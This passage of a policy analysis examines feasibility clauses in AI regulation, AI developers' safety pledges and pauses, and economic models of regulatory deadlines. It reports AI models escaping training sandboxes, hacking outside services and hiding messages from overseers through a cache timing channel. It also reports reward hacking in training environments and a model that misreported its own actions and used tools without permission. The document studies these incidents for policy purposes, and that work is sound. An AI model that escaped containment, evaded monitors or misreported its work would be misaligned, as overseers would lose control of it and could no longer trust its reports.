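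*AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff dated two days after the grace period ended, still advised businesses to review whether they had suitable marking in place. Tests of output, including output that has had ordinary edits, would be much better evidence of compliance than signatures or company statements.

The duty has changed what at least one major provider does, since Anthropic attributes its watermark to the AI Act. But Google DeepMind had published the method two years before the deadline, and the idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. So far, the law has spread existing technology. Harder problems, such as making marks that survive a full rewrite or stay in an open model, remain unsolved, and the feasibility clause excuses providers from solving them.

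### California's marking law

California's SB 942, signed in 2024, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that can detect it. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation "to the extent that it is technically feasible and reasonable". It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. As in the EU, providers must still include a disclosure when they can't feasibly meet these standards in full.

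California's lawmakers left text out of the law. Providers therefore don't have to watermark the kind of content for which the technology is weakest, but Californian law also gives them no reason to improve it. The EU's approach at least produced watermarks on longer text.

SB 942 also requires providers that license their systems to others to include a licence term preserving the system's ability to add the disclosure. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. This works between companies with a continuing relationship, but revoking a licence does not retrieve a model that someone has already downloaded.

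The law was due to apply from 1 January 2026. In October 2025 a second statute, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported both sets of rules taking effect in the same week. The shared date helped international providers, which could prepare one marking system for both places. Like the EU's relief, the seven-month postponement was an unconditional grace period, and it did not depend on any finding that marking was infeasible.

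AB 853 also extended the scheme to other companies in stages. From 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what users post and disclose it. Makers of cameras and phones must offer a hidden disclosure on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, but only to the extent that this is technically feasible and follows widely adopted standards. The later dates are sensible because platforms cannot display a mark until generators apply one in a format that platforms can read.

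California has no equivalent of the EU code to settle in advance what counts as feasible, so if a public attorney sues, a court will have to decide. This gives a firm more room to argue but leaves it less certain how good its marks need to be. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 for each day it continues.

### Best endeavours under the UK Online Safety Act

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets the UK go further than either marking law by ordering a firm to try to obtain technology it lacks. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains in its *Consultation* that it can issue two kinds of order, both called Technology Notices. The first requires a platform to use a specific accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The second, which covers only child sexual abuse content, requires the platform to use best endeavours to develop or source a technology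 to find it.

The process has several steps, some set out in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023):

1. The government sets minimum standards of accuracy, after advice from Ofcom.
2. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits tools that meet them.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the particular service from a "skilled person", who provides outside expertise.
4. Ofcom sends the provider a warning notice, which allows it to respond.
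5. Ofcom weighs the matters listed in the Act and issues a notice if it considers one necessary and proportionate.

A best-endeavours notice does not require an accredited tool to exist yet, but the technology that the provider develops or sources must meet the government's accuracy standards.

The main dispute is about end-to-end encryption, which services such as WhatsApp and Signal use so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. Because the company cannot read the encrypted messages, it cannot scan them for abuse images. It could check pictures on the user's phone before encryption, but critics argue that this defeats the purpose of encryption and creates a tool that governments could later use to search for other material. Supporters reply that, without some form of scanning, encrypted services become a safe place to share abuse images. In 2023, WhatsApp and Signal threatened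 to stop serving the UK rather than weaken their encryption.

Accuracy matters a great deal here because services check so many images. If a service checked a billion images a day and its tool wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 10,000 innocent images daily. Some would be family photographs that a stranger would then have to review.

In September 2023 the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could only require scanning where it was technically feasible and where accredited technology met the accuracy standards. This calmed the dispute but did not resolve it, because Section 121 refers to what is necessary and proportionate, not to technical feasibility. The minister's reassurance also fits an order to use existing technology much better than a best-endeavours notice, which orders a company to look for new technology. Such a notice would make sense precisely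 when no acceptable way to scan encrypted messages exists.

Ofcom has moved slowly. Its report to Parliament on the previous year still described preparatory work (Ofcom, 2026). It published its final guidance on Technology Notices on 8 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. Its advice to the government backed accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The UK government then published the accuracy standards in September, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). That was almost three years after the Act became law, and until then neither kind of notice had a standard to refer to.

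Audits provide weaker evidence than independent tests would. An audit can examine how a developer built and tested its tool, but an independent test would run competing tools on the same material and compare their errors. Independent testing is difficult with images that are illegal to possess, and an audit may be quicker. But when the main objection to a technology is that it may accuse innocent people, a measured error rate would be far more persuasive than a review of the developer's records.

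A best-endeavours notice would also be difficult to enforce against an unwilling company, because it requires the provider to try but not to succeed. A firm that believes scanning would ruin its product could run a research programme, report that nothing met the standard and leave Ofcom to prove that the firm had not tried hard enough. That would be hard to prove without a list of approaches worth pursuing, which the skilled person's report could set out beforehand.

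### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

For the most capable AI models, a duty may be infeasible because nobody is qualified to carry it out. A second EU code of practice, published in July 2025, covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its safety chapter applies to those with systemic risk, meaning risks serious enough to affect society at large. Signatories must test these models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them.

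The code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that relies on a failed search must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, and must justify the lack of outside evaluation in its report to the AI Office.

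This exemption is better designed than the one for marking because it specifies the effort a firm must make, gives a concrete example and attaches a consequence to the missing evaluation. But the developer controls most of the conditions that determine whether its search for an evaluator succeeds, including the fee, access to the model and the time allowed for testing. It could advertise terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report a shortage of evaluators. Simple additions would make this harder, such as requiring the developer to publish its call for evaluators and any offers it turned down.

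The exemption also has no final expiry date, so a developer may use it again for the next model, even if several years have passed and the shortage has become permanent. Twenty business days may be enough to hire an existing evaluator, but no one can establish and staff a new evaluation group in that time. The search condition therefore tests whether evaluators are available but does little to increase their number.

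The AI Office has been stricter about another excuse. Some developers' safety policies allow them to consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already done so. Uuk reports that the Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards on evidence and procedure. The same approach would suit a failed search for evaluators, since in both cases the developer would save money or time if its account were accepted.

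SB 315 in Illinois deals with the problem by delaying audits until 2028. The delay gives auditors a predictable source of work and time to recruit, which a developer's short search for someone to evaluate one model cannot do. But until then the public goes without those audits, even for developers that could already find an auditor. A stronger law would require outside evaluation now wherever evaluators are available and set a fixed date after which a failed search no longer counts as an excuse.

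### A feasibility study for chip security

The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require the government to assess what is feasible before it imposes the more demanding duties. Starting 180 days after enactment, the bill as introduced would require advanced AI chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location using techniques that are already feasible. This is meant to reveal chips smuggled to countries under export controls.

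The Secretary of Commerce would then have a year to assess whether the chips should have further security features, based on the features' feasibility, reliability and cost. Any that the Secretary considered appropriate would become mandatory within two years of the assessment. Chip makers would have to meet the basic requirement in the meantime, a form of interim standard that the EU did not include when it delayed its high-risk rules.

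A study with a deadline produces an official answer without waiting for a firm to break the rule or apply for relief. But the manufacturers know the most about what their chips can do, and they would have good reason to call extra features impractical. The bill as introduced would not require them to do research that might show the features are practical, and after a negative assessment only the basic requirement would remain.

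### The clauses compared

| Clause | Who decides what is feasible | Evidence | Effort owed | When the excuse ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | The AI Office or a national authority, guided by the code on marking | Use of the code's measures, or the provider's own proof | None beyond applying feasible methods; the code only encourages research | No fixed date; review of the code at least every two years |
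| California, SB 942 | The provider at first, then a court if a public attorney sues | Whatever the parties present | None beyond marking that is feasible and reasonable | No fixed date |
| Online Safety Act, section 121 (best-endeavours notice) | Ofcom | A skilled person's report and the government's accuracy standards | Best endeavours to develop or source the technology | No fixed date in the Act; depends on the notice |
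| EU code for general-purpose models, evaluator exemption | The developer, which must justify itself to the AI Office | An account of the failed search | An early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days | No fixed date; a new search for each model that needs outside evaluation |
| US Chip Security Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | A government assessment within one year | No research required of chip makers | Within two years of an assessment that favours further features |

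## Company pledges and pauses that wait for safeguards

Since 2023 several AI developers have promised not to train or release a model above a certain level of danger until they have the safeguards for it. Such a promise resembles California's bar on new nuclear plants, except that the company writes the condition, judges whether it has met it and can change it. Anthropic made the best-known promise and gave up its unconditional form in February 2026. Within months Anthropic and OpenAI stopped part of their work because models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

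### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), first published in September 2023, the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set no dates, so if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and traces laws in California, New York and the EU to these frameworks.

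Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal it or get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most likely threats and advise policymakers. The existing protections are in effect an interim standard with no final deadline for replacing it.

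Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because less careful rivals would continue and set the pace of development, while the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, since it cannot yet specify which tests will reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards will be enough.

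The first reason is serious, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have kept the pledge and added an exemption for that situation. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025. AINews quotes the clause, in which OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Version 3.0 reverses the default by requiring Anthropic to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

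- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them.

Neither duty would apply to Anthropic if even one careless rival were close behind. Neither would apply if the state of the competition were uncertain, because each duty begins only once there is good evidence about it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may therefore carry on unless it has good evidence that it should wait, whereas the car makers of 1972 had to prove that they deserved relief.

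The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow in practice. GovAI is probably right about what Anthropic should publish now, but that doesn't answer Mowshowitz's complaint. People who relied on the pledge learned that it could lapse before Anthropic had to give anything up to keep it.

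### Goals and reports in place of a stop

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals, most of them dated, to keep its safety research moving, and grades itself on them. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. It hopes that making the goals public will act as a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out, and says its earlier policy helped produce its current protections in this way.

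The update log in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows a mixed record. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that would find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays bounties to. It reported success in October 2026. In 24 comparisons on Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once, taking a day or two rather than weeks or months.

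Two ambitious security projects took longer. One tested what would happen if Anthropic ran its main work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. The other sought a way to verify that a given model had produced a given output. In May, Anthropic moved the first project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general security. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes for both projects, though it had put off matching physical security, and it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. A regulator who had asked in May whether isolation was feasible might have received an overly pessimistic answer.

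Alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, has fared worst. Anthropic met parts of its alignment goal but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal in October while it considered a replacement. That left the roadmap with no dated target for better alignment, even though Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

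Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that judgment. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, an April amendment lets the trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

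These reports can reveal serious problems. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another disclosure in the same report, an eleven-month gap in the coverage of the bioweapon filters. The old pledge was still in force for most of that time. The policy at the time allowed other controls for trusted users, so the gap may not have broken the pledge. But an outsider who read the pledge could not have known that the filters were off. The current policy requires Anthropic to report such findings, but they don't automatically stop any work.

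### OpenAI's August pause

Developers train their latest models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many tasks involve running code or using online tools, so developers keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

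According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its own version of Anthropic's policy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

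Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, cut risky work off from the internet and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

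OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored, though this varies widely. Regulators seldom get such figures, which would help them judge claims that monitoring is possible but too expensive. They would still need to check any figure that comes from the company itself.

OpenAI did not publish a test that the new defences had to pass before training could resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. A model was then approaching the limit set by the existing framework.

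### Anthropic's stops in April and July

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. According to a follow-up letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Any pledge to stop when something goes wrong has this basic weakness, because the company must notice the problem before it can act on the pledge.

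According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its riskier RL environments (the tasks and grading systems used in training) for several weeks. During this time it built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape, blocks them and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes.

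Anthropic restarted outside evaluations after asking the testers to commit to precautions, such as checking that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Restarting in stages is sensible because work that is already safe can resume before the hardest cases are resolved. But ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was still only planned.

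An earlier pause had a clearer condition for restarting. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and resumed using each one only after fixing it.

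To test whether flawed environments mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several models already on the market, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show that the April repairs were sufficient. Anthropic admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that it still misses some flawed environments.

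### The September pause and its end

By September OpenAI had replaced the live internet in frontier training with an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September a model found a way out through a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company then paused frontier training and told teams of its best hacking models to attack its research environment.

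These agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on. They also sent each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI published its full account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later.

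The second escape raises doubts about the first restart. In August, OpenAI said it was still installing new controls that would prevent any single compromise from opening a path to the internet. About a month later, one wrong setting opened such a path. OpenAI says its attacking agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's systems earlier in the year and found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

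Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban on live internet access will remain in place until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI has not described those safeguards.

| Stop in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Condition for restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | More flawed RL environments than reviewers could handle | Changes to RL environments | Repair and re-certification of each flawed environment | About a month |
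| OpenAI, announced in August | Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability | RL training of the latest models intended for release; largest planned run held separately | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring; no published test | Two weeks; largest run still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, from July | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | New classifier, stronger sandboxes and precautions by outside testers; manual review in some cases | Several weeks for most of the RL environments |
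| OpenAI, September | Escape from the offline world | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Attacks by its own agents, then repairs; no published pass mark | 11 days |

These pauses produced working safeguards within weeks, which suggests that containment had lacked staff and priority more than scientific ideas. Isolation, monitoring and software repair are familiar techniques, even if AI agents now do some of the work. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks had given no sign of such severe misalignment, and that finding the worst behaviour in advance remains difficult. Neither company made restarting conditional on solving that problem, so the pauses don't show what a developer would do if a safeguard needed years of research.

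These cases are even weaker evidence of how an external deadline would work. Each company chose a condition it could meet soon, decided when that condition had been met, and reported the result. It could also have relaxed the condition if waiting had become too expensive. Public incidents and pressure from Congress gave both companies strong reasons to act, whereas a legal deadline would also bind developers that had reported no incident or did not want to stop.

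### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the September training pause did not affect this model, and that it hoped to train the same base model further for use in later releases.

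The decision shows that poor safety results can stop a launch, even in a competitive market. But OpenAI probably lost little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that mainly endangered other people.

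### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more formal condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed them as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

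A safety case supports a main claim with smaller claims, each backed by evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer could argue that the model can't reach the internet and that, if it does, staff will notice in time to stop it. Attempted break-outs would test the first of these smaller claims, and measured detection rates would test the second. The September escape would have disproved the first, and the weakness METR and Redwood found would have cast doubt on the second. A reviewer would also have to ask whether a model clever enough to escape could evade the monitor too.

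OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some details, including tamper-proof records of agents' actions and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to a model's later use. After the September pause, OpenAI added large-scale attacks by its own agents to the evidence it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

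OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Safety engineers start by deciding what belongs to the system and under what conditions it will operate. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that applying such methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. The September escape is an example of the difficulty, since the model left the conditions its developers had planned for. If Long is right, a strict rule on safety cases could block training for years, while a loose one would let developers proceed on weak arguments.

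Much then depends on who judges the argument. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines ask for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management controls the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

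OpenAI's managers can approve their own safety case, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for rules that apply to more than one firm. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic wants a verifiable way to pace AI development across the whole field, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for in September.

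## Economic models of how firms respond to a deadline that may be waived

A deadline that binds every developer changes what firms do only if they expect the regulator to enforce it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for car makers and polluters. A simple model can show why some exemptions encourage research while others end it.

### When research pays

Suppose a firm must have a control technology by a fixed date, and the technology doesn't exist yet. The firm can spend R on research, which succeeds with probability p. If the research succeeds, complying costs a further C. A firm without the technology by then has to stop selling and loses L, unless the regulator grants it an exemption. The chance of an exemption is q for a firm that did no research and q′ for a firm that researched in good faith and failed.

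A firm that does nothing expects to lose (1 − q)L. A firm that does the research always pays R, pays C if it succeeds, and risks L only if it fails and the regulator then refuses relief. It therefore invests if:

(1 − q)L > R + pC + (1 − p)(1 − q′)L

The table uses invented figures (L = 100, R = 10, C = 20 and p = 0.6), so only the pattern matters.

| Terms | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of investing | Choice |
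|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions (q = q′ = 0) | 100 | 10 + 12 + 40 = 62 | Invest |
| Exemptions likely for everyone (q = q′ = 0.7) | 30 | 10 + 12 + 12 = 34 | Do nothing |
| Effort condition (q = 0.2, q′ = 0.9) | 80 | 10 + 12 + 4 = 26 | Invest |

In the second row, the research would probably work, but the firm has a 70% chance of escaping the rule without it. If the regulator treats firms that attempt the research the same as firms that don't, this firm stops investing once the chance of relief exceeds about 0.63. The general limit is 1 − (R + pC)/pL, which falls as the research becomes less likely to succeed. If the chance of success is only 0.3, the firm stops investing once the chance of relief exceeds about 0.47. If the chance of success is below 0.125, the firm does no research even under a deadline with no exemptions, because it would rather accept the loss than pay for research that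 is so unlikely to work.

The effort condition restores the incentive, even though a firm that fails has a better chance of relief than in the second row. The incentive depends on how much better a firm fares if it tried to meet the deadline than if it didn't.

A flaw in these terms is that the firm wants to do research but hopes it fails. After a failure, the firm expects to lose only 10, because relief is 90% likely, whereas success obliges it to spend 20 on compliance. If it could spend 2 on a token programme that the regulator mistook for a real one, it would expect to lose 12 instead of 26.

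Lowering q′ to 0.6 removes this temptation, because the real programme then costs the firm 38, the token one 42 and doing nothing 80. But this is harsh on a firm that tries honestly and fails, which now loses its market four times out of ten. A fee of 30 on every exempt firm would also work, even with q′ at 0.9, because the real programme would cost just under 37 and the token one 39. To deter token research, the regulator has to make failure cost the firm noticeably more than success, or be good at recognising token research.

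### Why regulators give in

So far q has been a fixed number, but a regulator usually decides on relief near the deadline, when it can see how much work firms have done. If no firm has the technology by then, enforcement would close plants or take products off the market, and customers and workers would share the loss. A regulator that meant its original threat may then prefer to relax the rule. Firms can foresee this, so they have less reason to invest, which makes it more likely that the regulator will face this choice. Economists call such a rule time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the deadline arrives.

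Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, treat this as a form of hold-up, where one party can exploit another because a deal depends on an investment that cannot be undone. Here the rule works only if firms invest in cheaper ways of complying, so a firm can force the regulator to drop the rule by not investing. Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem, but that tradeable permits can. Under a permit scheme, all firms may invest even if they never trade a permit. One plausible reason is that a firm that doesn't invest has to buy permits from those that did, so it bears the cost of its own delay. Permits need a quantity that regulators can measure and firms can exchange, such as tonnes of a pollutant, and no such unit exists for the robustness of a watermark or the security of a sandbox.

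US car makers installed pollution controls in the 1970s, after some delay. The basic argument seems unable to account for this, because no rule of this kind could work if firms always expected the government to yield. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988) explains the car makers' compliance by dividing the government into an agency and a president. The agency answers to the legislators who wrote the rule, so it always wants to enforce it. The president weighs the cost to the whole country and may prefer relief, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm doesn't know whether the agency or the president will decide.

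Kleit's model has two periods. In each, the firm chooses how much cheap early work to do, the government confirms or relaxes the standard, and the firm closes any remaining gap at higher cost, as a car maker might by selling fewer large cars. If the firm is certain that the president can grant relief, it does no early work, because any progress would only raise the standard it must meet.

Granting relief in the first period hurts the government in the second, because the firm has seen that the president can overrule the agency and so does no early work. A president will therefore grant relief only if the firm has fallen far short of the standard. Since a near miss brings no relief, the firm either meets the standard or misses it by a wide margin. If real firms behave this way, a regulator should be suspicious when an industry reports that it is nowhere near ready.

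Kleit calculates that a patient government can make the rule hold only if firms think the chance of a president able to grant relief is below roughly 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the cost of late work. For a government that cares mainly about the near future, perhaps because of an election, the limit falls to between 0.15 and 0.20. Kleit concludes that a government may have to be less "reasonable" to make its deadlines believable. By the same logic, the EU's delay of its high-risk rules gives firms more reason to expect another delay, although nobody has shown that firms put off compliance to obtain the first.

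Kleit's advice is too harsh for technology that may prove impossible. In Kleit's model, early work always produces the expected improvement, so any shortfall is the firm's choice and relief can only reward delay. Because no firm in the model tries and fails, it cannot be used to test the D.C. Circuit's view that a limited safety valve makes a strict rule easier to enforce. The one-firm example suggests that both views can be right, since relief for everyone discourages research but relief reserved for firms that tried can encourage it.

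In *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995) argue that a deadline causes problems whether or not it depends on the industry's readiness. If it does, firms have a reason to delay. If it doesn't, a government that cares about its industry will want to postpone the deadline if firms are not ready when it arrives. In their model, a domestic firm develops a cleaner technology in two stages, either of which may take several attempts. Their solution is a threat to impose the strict standard immediately, which the government can carry out in any period and which would force the firm to license a foreign technology.

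In the model, if the research is cheap, the firm does it even without a threat of regulation. If it is too expensive, no threat will persuade the firm, and the government regulates at once. In intermediate cases, the government does best to impose the standard with a probability just high enough to make the research worthwhile for the firm. That probability falls after the firm completes the first stage. The more a government values the firm's success, as it might when it wants to protect a national industry, the less likely the firm is to do the research.

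Officials would struggle to defend a safety rule that started at random, even though tax authorities choose whom to audit in a similar way. A regulator could get a similar effect by making an exemption easier to renew once the firm has passed a milestone that outsiders can verify. Rewarding progress would leave less room for token research than rewarding spending. But the threat of immediate enforcement in this model is credible partly because another country already has the technology. If nobody has it, immediate enforcement means stopping the activity, and a regulator would find it much harder to make that threat credible.

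### Holding back to avoid a tougher standard

A firm may also hold back because success would bring a stricter rule. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné compare it to prisoners of war who work hard at first and so show their captors how much more work to demand. New Jersey's handgun law created this incentive, and the EU's code on marking created a weaker version of it.

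*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied the idea to US car makers. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarises Yao's model as one in which the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could invent. An industry that chooses its investment jointly then has a reason to invest too little. But Yao treats the whole industry as one decision-maker, so no firm can gain from being ahead of another.

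Puller's model adds a competing firm. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved. The firms then compete for customers. The table compares this with the case where the regulator must keep its first standard.

| | Share of pollution cost per unit that firms must remove | Level of innovation | Share of the possible welfare gain achieved |
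|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, fixed standard | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, revisable standard | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A single firm facing a revisable standard does no research. With two firms, the freedom to revise the standard does almost no damage, because a firm that innovates can push the standard up and raise its rival's costs. Neither firm can safely neglect research, since the other would benefit by innovating first.

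This incentive depends on the innovator keeping its advantage. If 40% of each firm's progress leaks to the other, innovation falls by half, and at 80% it stops. This is a problem for AI safety because the public benefits when developers share what they learn. Anthropic's use of Google DeepMind's watermark, for example, spread the protection but gave Google little lead over a competitor. Where developers share their methods freely, a regulator cannot count on rivalry to motivate firms to fund the research and may have to fund some of it.

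The result changes when firms' compliance costs differ. If compliance is slightly cheaper for one firm, that firm has almost no reason to innovate more, because the regulator would relax the standard to protect competition. If its advantage is large, it may innovate heavily to drive its rival out, and the regulator allows this because pollution falls so much. If the advantage is larger still, the regulator stops regulating. Puller warns that these results depend on the chosen equations and does not claim that they hold generally.

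The effect of innovation on firms' costs also depends on the form of regulation. A regulator would cut an emissions tax as clean production became cheaper, so innovation would lower every firm's costs rather than raise them. Puller finds the same for auctioned permits that the regulator adjusts immediately. Gersbach and Glazer's more hopeful result for permits may therefore depend on how the scheme works.

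In Puller's model, the regulator changes one standard for all firms and never exempts individual ones. Individual exemptions could undo the benefit of competition, because a leading firm gains from a strict standard only if its lagging rivals have to meet it. Expecting the kind of late relief that worried the D.C. Circuit would therefore also give firms less reason to prepare.

### Rivals and outside suppliers

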